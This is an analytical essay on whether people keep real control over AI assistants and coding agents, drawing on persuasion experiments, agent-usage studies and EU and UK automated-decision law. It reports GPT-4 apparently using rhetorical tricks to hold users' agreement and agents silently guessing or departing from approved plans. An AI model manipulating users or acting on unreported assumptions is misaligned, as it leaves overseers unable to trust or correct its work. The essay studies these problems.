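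The study is better evidence of what GPT-4 wrote than of how GPT-4 affected the consultants. Walsh does not report how often they gave way, and without a comparison group it would be hard to say how many would have changed their minds anyway. Stackpole (2026), in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, puts the number of consultants at 244, apparently the wider group from which the 72 came. Downes, who writes about education and technology, objects that the model is out of date and that the task may not have had a correct answer. If it did not, GPT-4 may have been defending a reasonable view, as a human analyst might.

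Newer models may well respond differently, but a model that yields more easily is not necessarily easier to check. If it changes its answer whenever someone objects, the user learns nothing from its agreement. The researchers recommend checking facts outside the conversation, which seems right whether a model tends to yield too easily or too rarely. Like good overrides of risk scores, this requires a source of information other than the tool.

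People who resist an AI's output do not always make it better, either. The study grew out of a 2023 experiment with more than 750 consultants. BCG reported that those consultants got some of their best results when they did not try to improve on GPT-4's output. Experienced people can therefore accept bad work or reject good work, and most of the bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city did the latter when they departed from their tool.

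These conversations also make overrides harder to count. A consultant might object five times, receive five replies and then accept the original recommendation. The final report would show only the agreement. Even from the full conversation, it would be unclear whether the consultant found the last reply convincing or ran out of time.

### From opinions to decisions

There are good reasons to doubt that effects of this size would appear at work. Many people in the experiments did not change their judgments. In the shopping experiment, between 46% and 60% of ratings stayed the same after people read the AI summary, depending on the question and on whether the summary agreed with the reviews. Moving a summary from the middle of the search page to the top had no clear effect on people's intentions or support for policies.

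Knowledge seems to offer some protection. Summaries of benefits had more influence on people who knew less about the topic, although Xu and colleagues did not find this pattern for attitudes when the summaries described harms. Three of the writers Bhat and colleagues interviewed found the assistant constantly intrusive, and one of them, a trained writer, tried to type fast enough to keep suggestions from appearing. Caseworkers and judges are more like this writer than like someone with no settled way of doing the task. They also usually have a file to consult and are accountable for the result.

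A small shift in opinion also does not necessarily change a decision. Suppose screeners' levels of concern about a particular referral follow a bell curve, and each screener investigates if her concern passes a fixed threshold. Suppose also that a summary raises everyone's concern by a quarter of a standard deviation, about the size of the effect on attitudes in the search experiment. If half the screeners would have investigated without the summary, about 60% would with it. If only 2% would have investigated without it, about 4% would with it.

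On these assumptions, the summary would change one in ten decisions on borderline referrals and about one in fifty on clear ones. An evaluation that averaged over all referrals could easily miss the effect on borderline ones, especially if most referrals were clear. The Kentucky bail recommendations also had their largest effects in marginal cases. The asylum trial found no change, but it compared a few hundred cases of every kind, so it could have missed a real effect on the hardest claims.

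It is also unclear whether people resist more as they gain experience with an assistant. Two writers whom Bhat and colleagues interviewed said they read the first few suggestions in full, found them good, and then began accepting them without reading to the end. Each was writing a single short essay. Someone who uses an assistant every day for a year might become careless in the same way or learn where it tends to go wrong. We can't learn which is more likely from an experiment that lasts a few minutes.

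## What happens to the override when the assistant also acts?

People can stop an AI agent before or while it acts, as well as accept or reject what it writes. Software developers have used agents long enough to show how people's habits change. In coding records, they almost never refuse an individual action, often send back a plan, and interrupt more as they gain experience. It is less clear how much control this gives them, or whether they would keep that control in work that nobody can test or undo.

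### Three chances to step in

Suppose a developer asks an agent to find out why a booking website sometimes charges customers twice. The agent is a language model with tools for reading files, editing them and running commands. It uses the result of each action to choose the next. It might find the payment code, change a line, run the tests, see one fail and try something else. It continues until it finishes, it asks a question, or the developer stops it. Researchers call each stretch of work like this a turn.

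The developer can step in at three points. She can ask for a plan and approve it or send it back before the agent changes anything. She can make the agent ask permission for actions such as running a command, and approve or refuse each request. Or she can let the agent work and interrupt it if something looks wrong. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) lists much the same controls for agents that operate a computer.

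Approving a plan is most like the bail judge's decision, because the agent proposes something definite and the developer responds. Approving an action works the same way, but each decision is smaller and the developer may face dozens in an afternoon. Interrupting is different because nobody asks the developer for a decision. If she doesn't interrupt, a reader of the log can't tell whether she watched and was satisfied or had left the room. *The Work Behind Delegation* (Park, Arvi and colleagues, 2026), an observational study of 19 experienced developers, treats monitoring and waiting as separate stages. One participant said they sometimes watched YouTube while waiting.

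### Who makes the decisions in a coding session

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) estimates how people share decisions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, using about 400,000 sessions by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A language model read each transcript, listed the meaningful decisions, and sorted them into planning decisions (such as what to do, which approach to take and what counts as finished) and execution decisions (such as which files to change and which commands to run). It then assigned each decision to the user or to Claude, a procedure called decision attribution.

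On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions. In the booking example, the developer might decide that the website must never charge a customer twice, even if it sometimes rejects a genuine payment, and the agent might decide where in the code to put the check.

A typical session had about four turns, and each prompt set off about ten actions. Each prompt set off about eight when users made over 80% of the execution decisions, and about 16 when Claude made over 80% of the planning decisions.

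A long chain of actions can result from good instructions and doesn't necessarily mean that the person has lost control. Users whom the model rated as experts in the task got about 12 actions from each prompt, while novices got about five. Experts' sessions also succeeded more often. Anthropic counted a success as verified if there was firm evidence for it, such as passing tests. Novices had verified successes in 15% of sessions, compared with 28–33% for the groups rated intermediate or above. Someone who knows the subject can settle several questions in one instruction, so they may exercise much of their discretion before the agent starts. However, the model rated expertise partly by how precisely people framed their directions, so some of the link between expertise and long chains may come from the rating itself.

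### What the count leaves out

The shares give every decision the same weight. Suppose a session contains ten planning decisions, one of which matters as much as the other nine together, and the user makes seven of them. The study would report a user share of 70% whether or not the user made the most important decision. Weighted by importance, the user's share would be 83% if they made that decision and 39% if Claude did.

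The shares also don't show who framed the choice. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), an earlier study, looked at why Claude Code stops before anyone interrupts it. The most common reason, at 35%, was to offer the user a choice between approaches. If the user picks one, we can reasonably say the user decided, but Claude wrote the list of options. The child-protection screener was in the same position when she chose freely from three responses that didn't include the best one.

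People can reach the same plan in different ways. Park and colleagues also analysed developers' discussions on Reddit, where one developer described working out a solution alone and then asking the AI to look for weaknesses in it. Another described the task and had the agent ask questions until it had enough detail. Others had two models criticise each other's plans until they agreed. The first developer probably had the most influence on the approach, although all of them could have approved the final plan.

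Some decisions may never appear on the list. One developer in Park and colleagues' study said a plan can't hold everything they intend, and that the agent fills the gaps "by guessing". The developer discovered the guesses only when reviewing the result. If the agent assumed that two bookings from one email address came from the same customer, it might never mention the assumption, and a model reading the transcript could easily miss it.

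One of Anthropic's checks compared the model's classifications with computer logs, which showed code changes in more than 90% of the sessions labelled as writing or modifying code. This is good evidence that the model can tell what kind of work a session contains, but the logs can't show who made a decision. Anthropic says that sessions may be too long and complex for human labels to be treated as correct. It also left out sessions that ran without a person present, which make up a substantial share of use, so the 70% describes only people who were there to make decisions.

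### Refusals, rejected plans and interruptions

People grow more willing to let an agent act without asking as they gain experience with it. In its February 2026 study, Anthropic found that users with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, a share that rose to over 40% by about 750 sessions. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns among new users to about 9% among experienced ones. Anthropic attributes both increases to users switching from checking each action to watching the work and stepping in when necessary.

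This is plausible, but there are other explanations. At the time of the study, Claude Code asked for approval by default, so some newcomers may not have changed the setting. Experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more correction. People who continue for 750 sessions may also have been different from the start.

The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* points out that the increase in interruptions is also fairly small in absolute terms. If every turn were equally likely to be interrupted, the chance of at least one interruption in a four-turn session would rise from 19% to 31%, so most sessions by experienced users would still have none.

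Many interruptions aren't overrides. According to Anthropic, people supplied missing context or a correction in 32% of interruptions and changed the requirements in 5%. In another 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 14% the person had enough help or wanted to take the next step themselves.

People object much more often after the agent has finished than while it is working. In *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to publish their logs. In the Claude Code sessions, users interrupted 4.5% of turns, but they followed about 46% of prompts with a correction, a rejection or a report that something had failed. Counting only interruptions would miss about nine in ten of their objections. When turns are short, it is often easier to let the agent finish and then complain, and the median turn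 in Anthropic's February data lasted about 45 seconds.

The two datasets differ on how often Claude asks for help. Anthropic reports that Claude Code stops to ask for clarification more often than people interrupt it, especially on complex tasks. Baumann and colleagues found that Claude asked in only about 3% of turns, less often than people interrupted it. The developers they studied were early adopters working in public, so they may not be typical. The difference matters because a question from the agent lets people decide something they had not noticed.

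Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of requests to take an action but rejected 39% of plans. The two rates count different things, so they don't by themselves show that people read plans and ignore action requests.

A session may include one plan and dozens of action requests. If a user had a 3% chance of refusing each of 30 requests, the chance of at least one refusal would be 1 − 0.97³⁰, or about 60%. The true figure is probably lower, because refusals are likely to cluster in sessions that go badly. Even so, a 3% refusal rate could mean that users step in at least once in many sessions. Most requests may also be routine, in which case approving nearly all of them would be correct.

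People often reject a plan to improve it. The developers whom Park and colleagues observed went through several versions before they let the agent start. If people rejected 39% of versions, regardless of how many they had already rejected, they would approve a plan after 1.6 versions on average. The 39% shows that people take an active part in planning, but it doesn't mean that they abandon 39% of tasks or end up with a plan very different from the agent's first one.

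*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 203 developers, provides better evidence of inattention. It covered seven kinds of agent action, such as reading files that contain passwords or running destructive commands, and 64% of developers said they often approved at least one kind without close review. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, the figure was 61%. Developers can therefore review code carefully and still approve the agent's actions without close review. This can be dangerous, because a command that deletes data or exposes a password may leave no trace in the finished code.

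Wu and colleagues found that developers who gave agents more freedom also tended to approve actions with less scrutiny. They found no sign that these developers used more safeguards, such as restricting what the agent could access, so the developers do not seem to have been moving their attention from actions to better safeguards.

The survey gives some support to the idea that people focus on the plan. The most common reasons for intervening were that the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%) or changed more than the developer had asked (51%). Only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command. These developers seem to care most about whether the agent is doing the right job, which is mainly a question about planning.

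### Does using agents make people worse at overseeing them?

In their position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". They draw on earlier research and report no new experiment.

The argument begins with fatigue. Someone using an agent must pursue their own goal while judging a stream of requests and keeping track of what the agent has done. After enough requests, they stop reading closely. The argument then turns to skill. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation": the more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, so the operator is least prepared for the rare emergency that needs a person. Mitchell and colleagues think agents similarly weaken the knowledge and critical thinking that people need to oversee them.

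The paper also describes a possible feedback loop. Developers of AI systems often treat a user's approval as a sign of success and may use it in training. Tired people tend to approve plans that sound confident and are easy to skim, so training could produce more such plans and make careful review even less likely. The worry is reasonable, but the paper presents it as a risk, not as something researchers have observed.

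The approval figures are consistent with the first step but can't establish it, and the interruption figures are harder to reconcile with it. Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching whether people disagree with an agent less over time, which could mean they are giving in, but interruptions increased among Anthropic's users. Still, a person can interrupt more often and miss the errors that matter, and none of the usage studies shows whether people interrupted at the right moments.

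People's own accounts can't settle this. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 57% said they watched the agent and intervened when necessary. But *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), which includes a preliminary study of 12 people, found that users could describe paying less attention, though they might not notice it as it happened. The 17 developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) rarely monitored agents in real time, but they had less reason to because they mostly gave agents small tasks. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), about 31% of survey respondents reviewed changes step by step, and people tended to supervise the agent less closely as they became more confident in it.

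Control over plans also has weaknesses. Several of the developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed checked the agent's plan instead of its code, assuming that the plan accurately described what the agent had done. That works only if the agent follows the plan. Some also took passing tests as proof that the code was correct, but that depends on how good the tests are.

An agent's plan can also be convincing but wrong. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people used an agent for six simulated everyday tasks, such as booking a flight or paying a credit card bill. People who took part in planning and execution could repair poor plans and correct mistakes, but in some tasks their changes made the plan worse. Plausible plans also led people to trust the agent when it was wrong. The study used an older model. Current models probably make fewer mistakes, but those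 mistakes may be harder to spot if the plans are also more plausible.

To the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, Mitchell and colleagues reply that people using a search engine evaluate results, whereas people using an agent authorise actions while the work is still changing. They also think agents are improving too quickly for people to keep up. The February figures suggest that people do adapt, but we can't tell whether they are learning when to step in or just getting used to approving everything.

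Another objection is that better explanations and records will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues agree that these would help, but add that people still need the attention and knowledge to use them. They also recommend that organisations rotate staff between tasks and have people regularly do the work without AI.

Their claim about skill matters most to the idea that control has moved to plans, because people need to know the subject to judge a plan. One developer interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues had released a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier, and said, "I'm not a judge of Go, but it works." Expertise also seems to help when things go wrong. In Anthropic's June study, 15% of experts' troubled sessions still ended in verified success, compared with 4% of novices'.

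Many of today's experienced developers learned to program before they had agents, much as Allegheny County's senior hotline workers learned their job before the county introduced the risk score. If agents prevent beginners from acquiring the same knowledge, the effect may take years to appear. Mitchell and colleagues could be right about the long run even if experienced people now control agents well through plans and interruptions. To find out, researchers would need to follow people who learned their work with agents and see whether they notice serious errors.

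### From code to casework

Code is unusually easy to oversee because a developer can run it, compare it with the previous version and discard it before anyone uses it. Baumann and colleagues found that only about 59% of agent-written code ended up in what users saved to their projects. Anthropic acknowledges that where checking the work takes as much expertise as doing it, people may adopt its experienced users' style of oversight more slowly or in a different form. Only 0.8% of the actions in its wider sample of agent use appeared irreversible, but software made up nearly half of that sample.

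Agents are already doing office work. Anthropic's *How people are using Claude Cowork* (2026) found that people used its agent for general work roughly half the time on tasks that are part of many jobs but rarely anyone's main responsibility. Some of this work may be as easy to undo as code. If an agent puts files in the wrong folders, someone can usually move them back.

Child protection is different because the screener cannot test a plan before the agent acts on it. Suppose the hotline screener asks an agent to look into the report about the hungry boy. The agent could search the records, email the school, ask the police for information and open a case. The screener could review the plan first and remove a step, such as contacting the police, but she might never learn whether the plan was a good one. If the agency investigates the family and finds nothing, nobody can see what would have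 happened without the investigation.

Interrupting would also protect her less. She could stop a search halfway through, but she couldn't recall an email the school had already read. In coding, users most often object by letting the agent finish and then correcting it, but here that correction would often come too late.

The division between planning and execution may not carry over from software development to casework. A developer often has little reason to care which file the agent edits, provided the website works. In casework, execution decisions such as whom to call first and how to word a question can affect what a family says and whether they cooperate. If the screener made 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions, she might give up far more of her discretion than a developer with the same shares.

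Managers would have a similar problem. A manager who asks an agent to reorganise a team can reject its plan, but the results may take months to appear, and the manager can't also try the alternative for comparison. What counts as a good result may also change in that time. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) found that people had trouble checking the work of even a question-answering agent, partly because their standards for a correct answer were subjective and changed.

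The finding that people pay little attention to frequent, routine requests is the most likely to carry over to other jobs, since it doesn't seem to depend on anything special about code. People in those jobs may well also examine plans more closely than single actions, if the plans are short and they know the subject. There is much less reason to expect that they could rely on correcting mistakes afterwards.

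An agency could make casework a little more like coding by letting the agent prepare emails and case entries but not send or file them. Many developers want something similar. When Wu and colleagues asked what would make them give agents more freedom, developers asked for clear limits, visible actions or work that people could undo in more than half of the responses. The screener could then correct an email before it reached the school. But she would have a queue of finished work waiting for her approval, and she might start approving it out of habit.

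## Who decides when the assistant prepares everything except the signature?

In an organisation, the person who signs has the right to decide, but control over the outcome tends to pass to whoever shaped the file. That could be the worker who instructed the assistant, the manager who wrote its standing instructions or, to a lesser extent, the company that supplied it. Under European and British law, a signature does not necessarily count as a human decision when the signer merely approves a computer-generated one. It is much less clear how the law applies to an assistant that summarises and drafts but recommends nothing.

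### Proposals and agendas

In *Separation of Ownership and Control* (1983), the economists Eugene Fama and Michael Jensen divided decisions into four steps: initiation (proposing what to do), ratification (choosing which proposal to pursue), implementation, and monitoring the results. They called initiation and implementation "decision management", and ratification and monitoring "decision control". They argued that large organisations usually give management and control to different people, because managers who spend other people's money might otherwise approve projects that mainly benefit themselves.

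If an assistant lists the possible responses to the teacher's call, drafts the rationale and opens the case, it does most of the decision management. The screener ratifies and her supervisor monitors. An agency could reasonably present this as the separation Fama and Jensen described, but that separation protects an organisation only if the people in control have their own source of information. A screener who hasn't read the file has only the assistant's summary. If her supervisor asks the same assistant to summarise last month's cases, the monitoring will also depend on the assistant.

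People also can't approve an option that no one has proposed. The political scientists Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz made a similar point in *Two Faces of Power* (1962), when many of their colleagues measured power by who won open disputes. They argued that people also have power if they can keep an issue from coming up at all, for example by upholding customs that limit debate to safe subjects. In one of their examples, a professor plans to attack an old policy at a faculty meeting but loses his nerve and stays quiet, so the minutes would show no dispute.

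In the invented case, the screener's list did not include sending a field worker to the boy's grandmother. Bachrach and Baratz were mostly concerned with people who benefit from such omissions, but nobody benefits if the assistant leaves out the grandmother by accident. If a manager had told the assistant to list only responses that need no home visit, however, the manager would have exercised this kind of power over the case, probably without thinking of it as a decision about the boy. An agency needs to know why an option was missing to find out who decides.

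### How a superior loses control

Aghion and Tirole's *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. In their model, a superior can keep formal authority but lose real authority even if nobody disobeys her.

A superior and a subordinate each look into several possible projects. With probability E, the superior learns what all the projects are worth, and otherwise she learns nothing. The subordinate learns the same with probability e. If the superior is informed, she picks the project she likes best. If only the subordinate is informed, he proposes his own favourite and she approves it, because choosing blindly could be worse. If neither is informed, nothing happens. So

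probability that the subordinate has real authority = (1 − E) × e

Suppose the subordinate is informed 90% of the time and the superior 30% of the time. The subordinate then has real authority with probability 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63. If the superior gets busier and is informed only 10% of the time, that probability rises to 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, even though she has the same formal authority and still approves every project.

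She may also have good reason to let this happen. Suppose her favourite project is worth 100 to her, and his favourite is the same project 80% of the time and worth nothing to her otherwise. She can then expect 30 + 0.63 × 80 = 80.4 if she is informed 30% of the time, and 10 + 0.81 × 80 = 74.8 if she is informed 10% of the time. She loses less than 6 points by being informed less often, and the time she saves could easily be worth more.

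In the model, a superior gains less from checking when the subordinate is better informed. The gain from a small increase in E is proportional to 1 − eα, where α is the chance that superior and subordinate prefer the same project. With α at 0.8, raising e from 0.5 to 0.9 lowers 1 − eα from 0.60 to 0.28. If the same holds for assistants, people will read less as summaries improve, and a good assistant may take more control away from the signer than a poor one. The Home Office trial is consistent with this, since decision-makers spent less time on transcripts when they had summaries, but nobody measured how much they knew when they decided.

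Aghion and Tirole also show that a superior is more likely to approve a proposal with little or no review when the decision is urgent. Hotline referrals are often urgent, and a screener who must respond the same day has little time to read a long file.

Aghion and Tirole suggest counting how often superiors overrule subordinates as one way to measure real authority, but their model shows that this count could mislead. The superior overrules a proposal only if she is informed and the two disagree, which happens with probability E × (1 − α). In the example, the share of proposals she overrules falls from 6% to 2% when she gets busier. It would also fall to about 2% if she kept checking as before and the two came to agree 93% of the time. Aghion and Tirole add that subordinates may not propose what they expect a superior to reject, which would also lower the count. An assistant instructed to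 leave out unpopular options would have the same effect.

### When the subordinate is software

Much of the model depends on the subordinate getting a private benefit from his favourite project, such as a better career or an easier job. He works harder to find such a project if his superior is unlikely to overrule him, so a superior who checks less gets more initiative in return. Aghion and Tirole find that a firm does best if it gives each superior more subordinates than would be worthwhile if the subordinates' effort were fixed.

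An assistant doesn't put in more effort when the screener stops reading. The agency saves her time but loses her control, and gets no extra initiative in return. A manager might overload staff to encourage initiative among the people below them, but that reason doesn't apply to staff who supervise assistants.

The model also assumes that a subordinate who lacks information will say so, because at least one project would be so bad for him that he would rather do nothing than guess. An assistant has no career to protect, so it doesn't have this reason to admit that it lacks information, and a language model can write a fluent summary from an incomplete file. A supplier can train an assistant to express doubt, and an agency can test whether it does. But unlike the superior in the model, the screener can't infer from a proposal that the assistant was informed.

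Organisations can also try to bring a human subordinate's aims closer to their own through recruitment, training and pay. They can train or instruct an assistant too, but they can't pay it more for good work or hold it to account. Whether or not AI systems could have interests of their own, no organisation currently recognises such interests when it assigns authority, so it makes more sense to ask which people influenced the assistant's output.

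### Where real authority may go

The worker who writes the prompt may gain some influence over the outcome. If the screener asks the assistant to name every relative who has ever looked after the boy, the grandmother will probably appear in the answer. The screener then has more influence than someone who asks for a summary and chooses carefully from the list that follows, but she has to know that relatives matter. The coding data fit this, since users made most of the planning decisions and experts got more out of each prompt.

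Whoever writes the templates and standing instructions influences many more cases than any one screener. Suppose the hotline's template limits the assistant to three standard responses, and a fourth would be best in 4% of referrals. At 1,000 referrals a month, the template would omit the best response 40 times. Each screener might see only one or two of these cases, so none would be likely to notice a pattern. The manager who wrote the template would have decided part of each case without knowing anything about the families.

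A supplier influences cases in a similar way, through training, default settings and updates. A new version of a model might give more space to police reports and less to relatives in every agency that uses it. The supplier usually knows nothing about a particular case, so it lacks real authority in Aghion and Tirole's sense, which depends on being better informed. Its influence is closer to the agenda-setting that Bachrach and Baratz described.

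*Designing Decision Rights for AI*, published in June 2026 by MIT's Center for Information Systems Research, offers some evidence of how companies are dividing these roles. It draws on interviews with 27 executives at nine global companies and sorts decisions by ambiguity (how clearly the data determine the answer) and risk (how much harm a mistake would do). Its examples come from One New Zealand, a telecommunications company that had more than 50 AI agents in early 2026.

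| Type | Ambiguity | Risk | Example at One New Zealand | Main human role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | Low | Low | Selecting customers for a marketing campaign | Set the rules and watch for patterns |
| Consequential | Low | High | Upgrading a customer's plan | Set limits and handle exceptions |
| Exploratory | High | Low | Suggesting ideas for a campaign | Judge and revise the ideas |
| Strategic | High | High | Balancing demand and capacity in the network | Define the problem and make the decision |

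The researchers divide a decision into framing (defining the problem, its limits and what counts as success), acting, and learning from the results, and write that it "is not a single moment of choice". At One New Zealand, business units frame each use of AI, and every agent has a named owner who answers for its results. The chief financial officer owned an agent that reconciles accounts. Company leaders also ruled that an agent must never give a customer a wrong price, and the company used that rule to decide which customer requests needed a person.

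This is fairly good evidence that at least one company assigns some decision rights before any case arises. It doesn't show that authority moved, because the researchers don't describe who had it earlier. The account comes from executives, and One New Zealand approved some of the material, so it may describe how leaders want authority to work more accurately than how staff experience it. Marketing teams review the agent's choice of customers before each campaign but may give it more autonomy as they become more confident in it, which suggests a change is under way.

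MIT CISR's framework has a weakness in strategic decisions, where it matters most. People frame the problem and learn from the results while AI "supports acting", and acting includes gathering information and generating options. An executive could define the problem, make the final choice and still never hear of the best option. A company that uses the framework should probably treat gathering information and generating options as separate steps, with a named person responsible for what each one leaves out.

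Evidence from recruitment is less encouraging. Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* reports that the ICO, Britain's data-protection regulator, looked at 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. Employers tended to describe their tools as support for human decisions, but Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance* reports that people often had no meaningful involvement. The employers still had the right to decide but seem to have stopped using it. Some of this may have begun with older screening software, so these findings can't show what general-purpose assistants have changed.

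### When a score counts as the decision

Who decides also matters legally, because the rights of people affected by a decision may depend on the answer. Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects, such as the refusal of a loan. It has exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises. Cloisters' *CJEU’s first ruling on Article 22 GDPR* notes that lawyers had long worried about the word "solely", which leaves the rubber-stamping loophole that Green described.

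The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) narrowed that loophole in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA case. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates how likely a person is to repay a loan. A bank refused a loan to an applicant known as OQ, who then asked SCHUFA for details of the score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied scores and that lenders made the decisions.

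The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it, according to the ruling's text as reproduced by the law firm Michalsons. Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal blog, describes two arguments for this. First, the German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases", so the score practically determined the outcome. Second, if only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, applicants could lose their right to an explanation of the logic involved.

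The ruling puts a legal duty on the organisation that produces the score as well as on the lender, as Boardman, in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions*, explains. It also treats Article 22 as a ban in principle, so people don't have to object before it protects them, according to Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*

Suppose an asylum office in an EU country uses an assistant like the Home Office's to summarise interviews. An official reads the summary, decides, and has the assistant draft the letter. The assistant gives no recommendation or score, so it is hard to say what drawing strongly on the summary would mean. Even if the office found that it refuses 95% of claims whose summaries mention an inconsistency, officials might have made the same decisions without the summaries, as with bail recommendations, because the inconsistencies are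 in the transcripts too.

Such an assistant probably falls outside Article 22 as long as the official really makes the decision. It could fall within Article 22 if the summary included a line such as "the account is not credible" and officials nearly always refused those claims, because that line would work much like a low credit score. The order of the work also matters. If the official decides to refuse and then asks for a letter, the assistant has only drafted, but a refusal it writes before the official has decided is a recommendation, whatever the agency calls it.

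### The EU AI Act and preparatory work

The GDPR focuses on how a decision is made, while the EU AI Act focuses mostly on what a system is built to do. Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses, including recruitment, determining eligibility for public benefits and examining asylum applications. Article 14 requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, guard against automation bias, stop the system, and "disregard, override or reverse" its output.

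The Act therefore makes the override a legal requirement. It is easy to picture an official overriding a score, but to override a summary, the asylum official would have to put it aside and read the transcript. Article 14 would mean little in practice unless the official had both the transcript and the time to read it.

Article 6(3) exempts some systems from the high-risk rules even though their use appears in Annex III. A supplier can claim the exemption if the system performs a narrow procedural task, improves work a person has already completed, detects patterns in past decisions without replacing human review, or performs a preparatory task. An asylum office might expect its assistant to qualify because summarising sounds like a preparatory task.

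An assistant that prepares everything except the signature is unlikely to count as performing only a preparatory task under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). Such a task must come before the assessment and have very little effect on it. A tool that points an official to the relevant laws and internal guidelines could qualify because it doesn't analyse the case, but one that produces a recommendation or an evaluation of the case could not. A case summary that recommends nothing falls between these examples.

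The guidelines treat sorting visa documents into fixed folders and marking exact duplicates as procedural tasks, but a tool loses the exemption if it hides documents or labels them "useful" or "less useful". Summarising always involves that kind of judgement, because most of the material has to be left out. A regulator would therefore probably classify an assistant that summarises interviews for asylum officials as high-risk. A reasonable counterargument is that officials can still read everything the summary omits.

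Drafting is easier to exempt. If an official has written the decision and the reasons, an assistant that makes the text clearer is improving completed work. If the official gives only the outcome and the assistant supplies the reasons, there is no completed reasoning to improve. The experiments on AI writing suggest this distinction is sensible, because people's views can shift while they write with an assistant.

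An agency can't avoid the rules by splitting the assistant into parts. The European Commission would assess a summariser, an option generator and a drafting tool as one system if their joint output materially influences individual decisions, and would treat linked agents the same way. Adding a human approver wouldn't lower the classification. Systems that profile people, for example by evaluating their reliability or behaviour, can't use the exemption, so an assistant that comments on whether an asylum seeker seems truthful would almost certainly lose it.

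General-purpose assistants also raise the question of who is responsible. Under the draft, the European Commission would treat an assistant as intended for high-risk uses if its supplier markets it for practically any use and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk ones. A disclaimer in the terms of service wouldn't be enough if the advertising contradicted it. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) thinks this standard may be hard to meet, since many suppliers advertise their assistants for recruitment and public-sector decisions.

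An agency that turns the assistant into a tool for asylum cases may take on the supplier's duties if the supplier has properly excluded such uses. This rule fits fairly well with how real authority can shift. Someone who writes a template to summarise asylum interviews has changed what the assistant is for, and the agency may have to answer for that choice.

None of the high-risk duties apply to Annex III systems yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postponed them because the technical standards that suppliers need were delayed. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new date as 2 December 2027. An independent guide to the amendments, also called *Digital Omnibus on AI*, lists eleven changes, none of them to Article 14 or Article 6(3). According to the draft guidelines,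 public authorities have until August 2030 to bring certain older systems into line. The guidelines were open for comment until 23 July 2026 and would not bind the courts even in final form.

### Britain's test of meaningful involvement

The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 in the UK's version of the GDPR with effect from 5 February 2026, according to Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. Organisations may now make most significant decisions automatically if they tell people about them and let people comment, contest the result and ask for a human to intervene. A decision counts as automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in making it.

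Stricter limits remain for fully automated decisions that rely on sensitive data, such as information about religion, health or political opinions. These decisions generally need explicit consent or a legal basis tied to a substantial public interest. Asylum claims are often about these subjects, so whether a human was meaningfully involved in the decision has serious consequences for an asylum office.

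The Act leaves "meaningful" largely undefined, although ministers can make regulations about it. The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) offers draft criteria. The reviewer should have suitable training and the authority to change the decision, consider the relevant data behind it, and review it while they can still affect it. They should do this in every case, so checking a sample of summaries wouldn't be enough to show that people were involved in the rest.

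In one of the draft's examples, a clocking-in system flags an employee for lateness, and a manager reviews the data before deciding to issue a warning. The ICO counts this as meaningful involvement. But the manager can see the clocking-in records, which contain nearly everything there is to know about when the employee arrived.

An asylum official who reads the interview transcript and uses the summary as a guide would easily meet the criteria. An official who reads only the summary has authority, can change the outcome, and has considered all the information they had, but whether they meet the criteria depends on what "the relevant data" means. They do if it means the summary, but may not if it means what the claimant said. The second reading seems closer to the purpose of the rule, because otherwise an organisation could meet the criteria more easily by giving the reviewer less to read.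 The consultation on the draft closed on 29 May 2026.

The same Act has a much weaker test for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process gives no person an opportunity to "accept, reject or influence" them. That opportunity is almost the same thing as the override moment. An intelligence officer who could have rejected a result but approved it unread would satisfy this test, while an asylum official who did the same would probably fail the ICO's.

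The tests give different answers for an assistant that summarises and drafts but recommends nothing.

| Test | The official reads the full file | The official reads only the summary |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Not an automated decision | Probably not, unless the summary settles the outcome |
| EU AI Act, Article 6(3), for a listed use | Exemption doubtful | Exemption equally doubtful |
| UK, meaningful involvement | Involvement is meaningful | Unclear |
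| UK intelligence services | Not entirely automated | Not entirely automated |

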